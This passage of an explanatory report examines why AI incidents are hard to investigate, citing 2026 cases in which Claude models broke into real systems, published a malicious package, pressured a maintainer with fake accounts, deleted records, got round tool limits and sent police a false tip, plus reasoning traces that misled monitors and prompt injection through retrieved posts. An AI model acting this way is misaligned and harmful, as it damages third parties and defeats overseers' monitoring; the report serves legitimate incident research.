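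A replay that does produce the wrong dose is more informative, because it shows that the current system can make the error. If the error appears in 40 of 100 tries with her father's wording, his account becomes much more credible, though this still would not prove what he saw. A single wrong answer after many attempts with leading questions would be much weaker evidence, so she should record the date, the full text and every try that does not reproduce the error. She could then change one detail at a time to see what makes the error more common.

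### What more access would add

The daughter has what testers call black-box access, meaning she can choose what to type and see what comes back, but cannot see how the system produces it. This is often enough to demonstrate a failure and find the conditions that trigger it. But she has no direct way to tell whether the failure came from an outdated database entry or a misreading by the model.

Grey-box access shows part of how a system works. If the vendor showed a researcher the system prompt and the database entry attached to the question, she could distinguish between those two explanations in the current system. A developer might also provide the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, the short pieces of text that make up its answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model will produce that exact answer in that context. A researcher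 could therefore measure the probability of a one-in-10,000 answer without waiting for it to appear. The result would usually understate the risk, because the model could express the same wrong dose in many ways.

An investigator with white-box access can examine and change the model's parameters and internal activity. For example, she could remove the extra parameters a vendor had added and see whether the error disappeared. She could also alter part of the internal activity while the model processed the dosage entry, to test whether that part affected the answer. Such experiments can provide evidence about causes inside the model that prompting alone could not, although the results can be hard to interpret.

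Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose developer has published its parameters. If the pharmacy's vendor had used such a model, a researcher could download it, but she would still lack the system prompt, the database and the vendor's code. She would also need the activity log to see what the father typed, because the parameters don't record it. An investigator with complete access to the model may therefore know less about this conversation than someone with a good log and no access to the model.

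### Why many incidents go unreported

Some people harmed by an AI system never learn that one was involved. Richards and colleagues use the term "participants" for people harmed by a system they did not choose to use, such as one that screens job applications. The developer was unidentified in 32% of the incidents affecting participants. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, and most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. When students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates in 2023, the police could not recover any of the images, so they had nothing to trace. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private group chats, and copies might have survived on somebody's phone.

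Others know that AI was involved but don't know whom to tell. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes calls for a national incident database in the United States, which had no central one. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, list roughly 23 organisations involved in incident reporting and seven that deal specifically with AI or algorithmic incidents. The daughter could complain to the pharmacy, a medicines regulator or the AI Incident Database, but none of them would necessarily inform the developer. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users both reported too little.

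Terms of service may prohibit automated queries or attempts to get around a product's safeguards, although a researcher may need to do either to reproduce a rare failure. The company can suspend her account, and she may fear a lawsuit. Even if the company makes no threat, the possibility of suspension or a lawsuit can discourage researchers from testing a product or publishing what they find.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting practices from software security, where companies often invite outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules, so that companies could more easily reproduce the flaws and sort the reports. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and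 follow the rules. The paper also proposes a way to share each report with everyone it affects, since a flaw in one developer's model may appear in products built on it or in rival models.

Companies have reasons to be cautious. A person who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions may be a researcher or may want a bomb, and the requests can look identical. A published method for defeating a safeguard can spread before the developer can fix the problem, which may require retraining and retesting the model. An open invitation could bring in thousands of poor reports, and engineers may be unable to reproduce a real failure if it is rare. Rules on registration, dangerous topics and when to publish could address much of this. They would also give the company more control over its critics, so someone outside the company may need to settle disputes about who acted in good faith.

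Such protection would help a researcher test the pharmacy's chatbot, but a promise from the model's developer would not bind the vendor or the pharmacy, so she would need permission from all three to be safe.

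## Why can a developer with full technical access still not know what happened?

A developer can test its own model without anyone's permission. It can inspect the parameters, rerun old versions and search whatever logs it has kept. Even so, developers have published explanations in which they said only what "may have" happened, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced one of its explanations within six weeks.

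Five obstacles appear in these cases. Having a model's parameters is not enough to explain its behaviour. Several changes can combine to produce a fault that none of them produces alone. Privacy rules can stop engineers from reading the conversations that went wrong. The relevant transcripts can be a tiny fraction of an enormous store. A company may also have reasons not to look for problems.

### Changes that combine

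OpenAI knew what it had changed in the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to the company. The changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that they "had looked beneficial individually" but might have made the model more flattering when combined.

To test this properly, the developer may have to train and test a version of the model for every combination of changes. Each change can be in or out, so *n* changes give 2ⁿ versions: 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Testing each change on its own takes only *n* versions besides the original, but cannot reveal interactions between changes.

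A developer can instead start with the faulty update and remove one change at a time, which takes less work. If removing either the feedback change or the memory change stops the flattery, both were needed to cause it. But if either change alone was enough, the flattery continues after the developer removes one, and the test wrongly rules out both.

### Conversations that engineers could not read

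In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software drop the most probable next token as it generated text. None of the bugs was in the model's trained parameters, so an investigator who examined only the parameters would have missed all three.

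Anthropic's privacy controls limited how and when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly ones that users had not sent in as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company's standard tests had also missed the decline. Symptoms differed between the platforms that run Claude, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

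Trying to reproduce users' complaints was a poor substitute for reading their conversations. The routing bug at first affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but once a conversation had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages tended to go there too. Some users could therefore get bad answers repeatedly while an engineer trying to reproduce the problem got none. The usual upper bound on a failure rate did not apply because it assumes that the tries are independent, and these were not.

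The engineers couldn't read the missing conversations, but access was still possible as long as Anthropic stored them. A user could release a conversation by submitting it as feedback. Under zero data retention, there might have been nothing to read. Letting engineers read every conversation would make such bugs easier to find, but it would also expose what many people have told a chatbot about their health.

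### A misunderstanding about the internet

The transcripts that Anthropic needed in July 2026 came from its own tests, so privacy was not the difficulty. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the first results from a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

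All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target's machines and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a testing firm, provided the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

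The misunderstanding lay in network settings and in what two companies had told each other, so nobody could have discovered it by examining the models. Neither company learned until July that the connection was open, although the earliest of these three incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

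### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

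Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. When relevant transcripts are this rare, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would flag about 48,000 harmless ones. People could not have read the 9.2 million transcripts, because at ten minutes each that would take more than 750 years of full-time work. Ten minutes may also be too little for runs like these seven, which each recorded about 10 to 34 hours of activity.

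Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest check on the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

Routine monitoring had not caught the incidents when they happened. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests, in some cases live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It gave no sampling rate. If it had randomly sampled one run in ten, the chance of missing all seven would have been 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

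### What the models wrote about themselves

The transcripts did not settle why the models had attacked. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their reasoning traces they often described real systems as part of a simulation. The company thought it "arguably" reasonable for them to believe this. It also cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

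By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were also reckless. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 supported the new explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the PyPI run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, but during the run the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. It could evidently recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task.

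Researchers also used resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point after editing what it had just read. They did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package. When the evidence that the target was a real system was stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way.

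So the model's written doubts about the simulation did little to restrain it. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet had more effect. When the researchers added one, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Resampling also undermined July's most encouraging observation, that the internal research model decided to stop attacking. In most reruns it kept attacking, so the original decision may have been luck. The original transcript could not have shown this, because it records only one of the ways the run could have gone.

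A misleading reasoning trace can fool both human readers and monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read these traces after a run, it found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic also had the parameters, and it used two tools to examine the models' internal activity. One describes that activity in ordinary language, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the first tool's descriptions can be false, and the second gives only scores for single words. Even with full access to the parameters, Anthropic said that it still put the most trust in the reasoning traces and the models' answers to questions, the kind of evidence that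 had misled it in July, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

Another weakness of reasoning traces is that training on them might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but it disclosed in its August post that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used models' reasoning traces. It did not name the affected models.

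Anthropic searched for a cause in training, but the results were inconclusive and it identified no single root cause. It suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 sets of such tasks. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with the scoring of its own work. This shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. The company also found examples of biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on.

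### A false tip in the spam folder

The September search was for break-ins, but a model can cause trouble without one. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

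Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. That would place the discovery after the September report, so the search of 481 million transcripts either did not cover this run or did not bring it to anyone's attention. This may be because the search treated internet access as the first warning sign, and a model working on live web pages has internet access by design.

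The police held the rest of the evidence. After Anthropic alerted them, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Until then, both Anthropic and the police had a record of the event but no reason to look at it.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it withheld the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

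### The same model in somebody else's test

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that models in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI was the deployer, since it ran the models and set the conditions. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters, conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive".

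The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the institute's figures quoted in Cyber Daily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

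The misunderstanding with Irregular cannot explain this incident, because the institute had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Yet Mythos 5 again described its targets as simulated. This suggests that the open connection in Anthropic's tests allowed the model to do damage but was not the main reason for its behavior.

The institute had inside knowledge of the test and could explain its own choices. It began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity, and it scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behaviour. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute listed five possible contributing factors in its technical report and had not explicitly told the models what they were prohibited from doing online.

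Its researchers then tried to find out what would have stopped the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that Mythos 5 would read just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and used a simulator in place of the internet.

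With about four additions, when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section that stated "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt sentence kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the output the model had just read, while the institute put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

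The institute could also compare rival companies' models, because it had the full reasoning traces of every model it analysed. In one comparison, six of the seven models, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

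But the institute could not see how Anthropic had trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, and they say that checking this would require detailed information about the training. Anthropic has that information, though it had not been enough to identify a root cause for the earlier incidents.

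Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The institute's researchers thought test awareness might explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic can compare models it trained in different ways, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would also do well in Anthropic's simulations. Separating the two explanations would require a test that the model does not recognise.

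Neither organisation was a neutral investigator, since one had designed the test and the other had built the model. They discussed their findings as they worked and published separate reports. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted versions. The institute is also giving METR access for an independent review.

### Reasons not to look

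A deliberate decision not to investigate is hard to document because it leaves little evidence. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the law gives companies a motive to make that decision. A victim who sues for damages has to establish harm, and her lawyers would want to obtain any frank internal record of what went wrong. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. A company facing such claims might prefer that its staff not record that its chatbot gave a wrong dose and a man fell ill.

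Developers also have strong reasons to investigate. A fault costs less to repair after ten complaints than after ten thousand lawsuits, and a plaintiff may be able to use a failure to investigate against the company. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, considers incident data extraordinarily valuable for making products safer, and says many companies already collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints and bug reports. He recommends that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This would help developers fix faults but would do little for outside investigators.

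McGregor cites no company that declined to investigate for fear of a lawsuit, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly fits his argument. The company stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw signs of trouble, informed victims who had noticed nothing, and later published an explanation less favourable to its own models. But it began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, when the January incident was about six months old.

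Anthropic's August post describes a smaller failure to act on a warning. Automated monitors had flagged some training tasks as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company did not explain the dismissals. The reviewers may have been under pressure to keep training on schedule, or frequent false alarms may have made them careless.

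Complaints and bug reports are an imperfect substitute for incident records because they can omit the harm. If the pharmacy's vendor files the daughter's complaint as an error in the dosage database, its engineers may correct the entry the same day, but anyone who later searches the vendor's records for injuries will not find her father's case.

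## How do customisation and integration hide the cause?

When the vendor's engineers correct the dosage entry, they also change the system that an investigator would need to test. The same thing happens whenever a company rewrites an instruction, updates a filter or moves to a newer model. By the time the daughter's complaint reaches somebody who can investigate it, most of the assistant's parts may have been replaced under the same name and logo.

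### From the tested model to the product

At least eight layers can make the product a customer used behave differently from the model the developer tested. The table gives typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Who changes it | Who hears of the change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually the vendor | The developer, if it runs the training | Training examples and adapted parameters, while somebody keeps them |
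| System prompt | Developer, vendor and pharmacy, each for its own part | Often only the author | A version history, if the author keeps one |
| Retrieved documents | The pharmacy, or the author of any page the system reads | Often nobody | The current text, and older text if the database saves it |
| Memory | The software, as the customer uses it | The customer, if he looks | The current notes, unless he deletes them |
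| Filters | Developer, cloud company or vendor | Customers, if the company announces it | The filter's version and decisions, if the log includes them |
| Tools | The vendor or the tool's maker | The vendor, if the maker announces it | The maker's change log and the vendor's log of calls |
| Routing between models | Whoever runs the router | Often nobody | The name of the model that answered, if the log includes it |
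| Version updates | The developer, though the vendor may choose when to switch | The vendor | The version's name, and the old model until the developer retires it |

Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on examples of a particular job, such as a vendor's past conversations with customers. It can weaken the caution that a developer trained into the model, even if every example is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on ordinary maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers from them succeeded more often. Both models date from 2023, but *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites similar losses in several model families and in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

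A vendor can't rule out that fine-tuning will weaken a model's safety behaviour just by reading the training examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers selected harmless examples that produced internal activity in the model similar to that produced by harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the model's safety behaviour.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys researchers' competing explanations for the effect. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, so a small change there is enough to undo it. It may depend on a small fraction of the parameters. Or the model may drift back towards what it learned from its far larger original training data. Until researchers know which explanation is right, a vendor has to test its adapted model to find out what the fine-tuning did.

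These experiments measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they gave wrong doses. They make it plausible that fine-tuning could also weaken a behaviour such as referring dosage questions to a pharmacist, but they don't show that it does.

Several parties may write parts of the system prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe a hierarchy in which the developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. Most parties see only what they wrote, and in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the full set of instructions.

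The position of text in this hierarchy can affect the answer. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. An investigator who recovered every instruction but not its position might therefore fail to reproduce an answer. Asking the chatbot for its instructions is unreliable because some companies tell their models not to reveal them. Microsoft suggested wording for such a ban to companies that use OpenAI's models through its cloud.

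Retrieved documents can change even if none of the companies does anything. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests AI products on his blog, described an example from February 2025. A user of the social network X posted instructions and an invented keyword there. Grok searched X when composing answers, so when somebody typed the keyword, it replied with a haiku praising a product called Glif. If the user had deleted his posts, xAI would have needed a log to explain the haiku, showing what Grok had retrieved.

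Memory and account details can give each customer a slightly different system. Willison also reported that, in late 2024, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could use these details to write instructions that took effect only for one named person. Anyone else who asked the same question would have got a normal answer.

Filters can block an answer or send the request to a different model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, as Claude Mythos 5 with classifiers in front of it. The classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. If they had treated a question about a medicine as chemistry, an investigator who tested Fable 5's parameters would have been examining a model that never received the question.

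Anthropic withdrew both models three days after the release, following a government order, and made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July. In between, it trained a new classifier to block a known way around the safeguards. Fable 5 therefore kept the same name but had different filters in July than in early June.

A model reads a description of each tool before using it. Ezell and colleagues warn that the description of an innocent-looking tool may contain hidden instructions. If the tool runs on its maker's server, the maker may be able to change the description after the vendor has approved it.

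Developers usually document new versions of a model better than other companies document the rest of the system's layers. But a vendor can't tell from a notice that the model has changed how its own product will behave. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that customers may be unable to see what changed or may lack the capacity to reassess it.

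### A replay with four versions

Suppose a regulator investigates the pharmacy case and obtains everything needed to rebuild the assistant: the vendor's fine-tuned model, the developer's original model, and a backup of the pharmacy's database from the day the father asked his question. The regulator puts his question to four versions of the system, 400 times each, and counts the wrong doses. (The figures are invented.)

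| | With the database | Without the database |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 24 of 400 (6%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| Original model | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 0 of 400 |

If the fine-tuning and the database caused errors independently, the full system should give about 2 + 3 = 5 wrong doses. It gave 24. The difference is the interaction between the two parts:

24 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 19

About four-fifths of the wrong doses came from the combination. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess of 4.75 percentage points, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 7 points.

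One possible explanation for these numbers starts with a badly laid-out database entry, which gives a weekly dose but puts the word "weekly" in a separate column. The original model usually quotes the entry in full, including "weekly". The vendor's model, which was fine-tuned on short, friendly answers, tends to give only the number. Without the database, it has no number to give, so it usually refers the customer to the label.

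The counts alone don't prove this explanation. Removing the database also shortens the model's input, which could by itself change the answer. A better test would keep the database and move "weekly" next to the dose. If the errors nearly disappeared, the regulator would have good evidence that the layout mattered.

Now suppose the companies had investigated separately. The developer tests its original model without the database and finds no wrong doses in 400 runs, though by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. The vendor tests its fine-tuned model without the pharmacy's data and finds two. The pharmacy tests its database with the original model and finds three. Each company could honestly report an error rate below 1%, even though the product customers used had a rate of 6%.

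The vendor could have found the problem by testing the finished product, but only with the pharmacy's real data, because a tidy sample database might have had "weekly" in the right place.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to divide the blame. Removing the database prevents 22 of the 24 wrong doses (92%), and restoring the original model prevents 21 (88%). Under a "but for" test, the database and the vendor's changes to the model are each responsible for about nine-tenths of the errors, so their shares add up to far more than 100%. The developer could truthfully say that its model was safe until the vendor changed it, and the vendor that its version was safe until it was used with the pharmacy's data.

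This experiment varied only two layers. Varying all eight in the same way would take 256 versions and 102,400 runs. Software can handle that number, and an investigator can skip combinations that seem irrelevant. Obtaining the old and new states of every layer from whoever has them is harder.

### Why the architecture may have no single description

An investigator might ask the vendor for a diagram of the assistant's architecture. The diagram would show how the parts normally connect, but it might not show which parts produced the father's answer.

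Cobbe and colleagues explain that a supply chain can differ each time it runs, because the result of one step can determine where the data goes next. In their example, one service detects a face in a video, which triggers a second company's service to identify the person. That may trigger a third system to record the match and raise an alert. If the first service had found no face, the other two would not have been used. The full supply chain may become clear only after the system has produced its result.

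A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often can't see any further along its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The pharmacy knows its vendor and may know which developer trained the model, but it may not know that the vendor's search tool comes from another firm, which rents its own model from somebody else.

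Public sources only partly fill this gap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped relationships between organisations involved in AI. They started with 36 large model developers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. Their map contains about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without names that appeared only once or twice.

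The map could help the daughter find out which companies have announced a partnership with the developer. But it is built from public documents, which leave out private deals, and it covers large developers most densely, so a small vendor with one pharmacy contract could easily be missing. Even a complete map would not show which filter or prompt was running on a given day, because it records relationships between organisations.

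Two people who report the same kind of failure may also have used different systems. In the AI Incident Database, a "variant" is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. But Paeth and colleagues say that reports about the same kind of product often lack technical details that would distinguish one event from another. If a second customer received a wrong dose a month later, after the vendor had changed the prompt and the developer had updated the model, an editor working from news reports would probably treat it as the same failure, even though it could have had a different cause.

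Even if each company kept a careful history of its own part, the investigator cannot see the full configuration until somebody collects the histories and matches their times. The matching can fail although all the companies cooperate. For example, the vendor may record only the day on which it changed a prompt, while the pharmacy updates its database every hour. If one company overwrote its old version, nobody can reconstruct the full configuration, however good the other records are.

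### Models that their developers cannot trace

A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download may not even know that a product based on the model exists, whereas one that runs the model on its own servers at least knows which companies pay to use it.

In March 2024, as Willison noted, xAI released the parameters of Grok-1 under a licence that allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result. The licence doesn't require companies to tell xAI about their changes. xAI distributed the parameters as a torrent, in which people who have already downloaded a file pass pieces of it to others, so it has no complete list of who has a copy. A vendor could fine-tune the model, rename it and sell it to a second vendor, who could fine-tune it again.

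If the pharmacy's assistant ran on such a model, xAI would have no log of the father's conversation, no record of the fine-tuning and no way to withdraw the faulty version. xAI could publish a warning, but the pharmacy would recognise it as relevant only if it knew which model its assistant was based on, and even the last vendor in the chain may not know that.

An investigator who obtains the assistant's parameters can compare them with those of published models. Light fine-tuning usually leaves most parameters close to their original values, so the comparison can be strong evidence of where a model came from. But the vendor may refuse to provide the parameters. Conversations with the assistant can provide clues, such as a phrase or an error typical of one model family, but these are weaker evidence because a model's training data sometimes includes other models' published answers.

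If a model's parameters are published, anyone who saved a copy of the original model can still use it in a replay years later, whereas a developer can retire a model that runs only on its own servers. In the pharmacy experiment, outsiders with a saved copy could repeat the 400 runs that used neither the fine-tuning nor the database. They would still need the vendor and the pharmacy to repeat the other three versions.

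### What outsiders could check about Grok

In the pharmacy case, the layers belong to different companies. xAI both trained Grok and ran the chatbot, but outsiders had trouble working out which layer had failed.

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa after a change to its system prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday. Nearly two days later, xAI said that an employee had made the change without authorisation and that its review process for such changes had been "circumvented", according to *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was ‘unauthorized’* (Associated Press, 2025).

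Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist outside xAI, had already come close to this explanation. She sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true and got an answer about white genocide. Grok's replies to different people made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary. Golbeck concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" the response. Her test was good evidence of a deliberate instruction, but only xAI's internal records could show who had written it and whether a manager had approved it.

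xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In principle, outsiders could now check the next explanation.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated code "upstream" of the chatbot, which unexpectedly added a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, and traced the behaviour to three passages in the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

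Before xAI gave this explanation, outsiders had suspected different text. xAI had recently updated the public prompt, which, according to a Verge report cited by PolitiFact, now included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison's best guess was that this line and a neighbouring one had caused the problem. After xAI blamed other passages, he found that the "not afraid to offend" line was not in the history of the published prompts.

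This is consistent with xAI's explanation, since the prompt file would not contain the old instructions if other code had added them. But for the same reason, outsiders could not use the published prompts to confirm the explanation. Willison noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and suggested automating this. Automation would help with ordinary changes to the prompt, but it could still miss text that other code adds when the chatbot runs.

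Outsiders could check other parts of the story. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget reported that some of the offensive replies came without any such prompting. Anyone could verify this from the public threads while the posts stayed up. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist antisemitic posts*. Unprompted replies undermine the claim that users manipulated Grok into every post, but they are compatible with xAI's more detailed account, in which the old instructions pushed Grok towards controversial answers.

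Another objection, which Willison quotes, comes from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If so, the instructions triggered the behaviour, but Grok's training made it possible. This would be an interaction like the one in the pharmacy experiment, and xAI's ablations would not have revealed it if they varied only the instructions. Outsiders could have partly tested Bicking's claim by giving the three passages to other models, but they could not have reproduced the original conditions because they didn't have the rest of the text that Grok received.

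A few days later, Grok 4 produced the name "MechaHitler" again, this time because of documents it had retrieved. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the July incident. An investigator who knew about the first incident could easily have blamed the old instructions. xAI's repair was also misleading, because it changed the system prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The layer a company repairs is therefore weak evidence of which layer failed.

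On 21 July, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a bipartisan group of senators and representatives asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May, whether it had followed its usual testing process before the July update, and whether there had been any warning signs. Outside testing could not answer these questions because they concern internal records. xAI's promise in May applied to employees who edit the prompt. A programmer who changed code upstream might have complied with the new rule and still altered Grok's input.

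### Who should answer for the combination?

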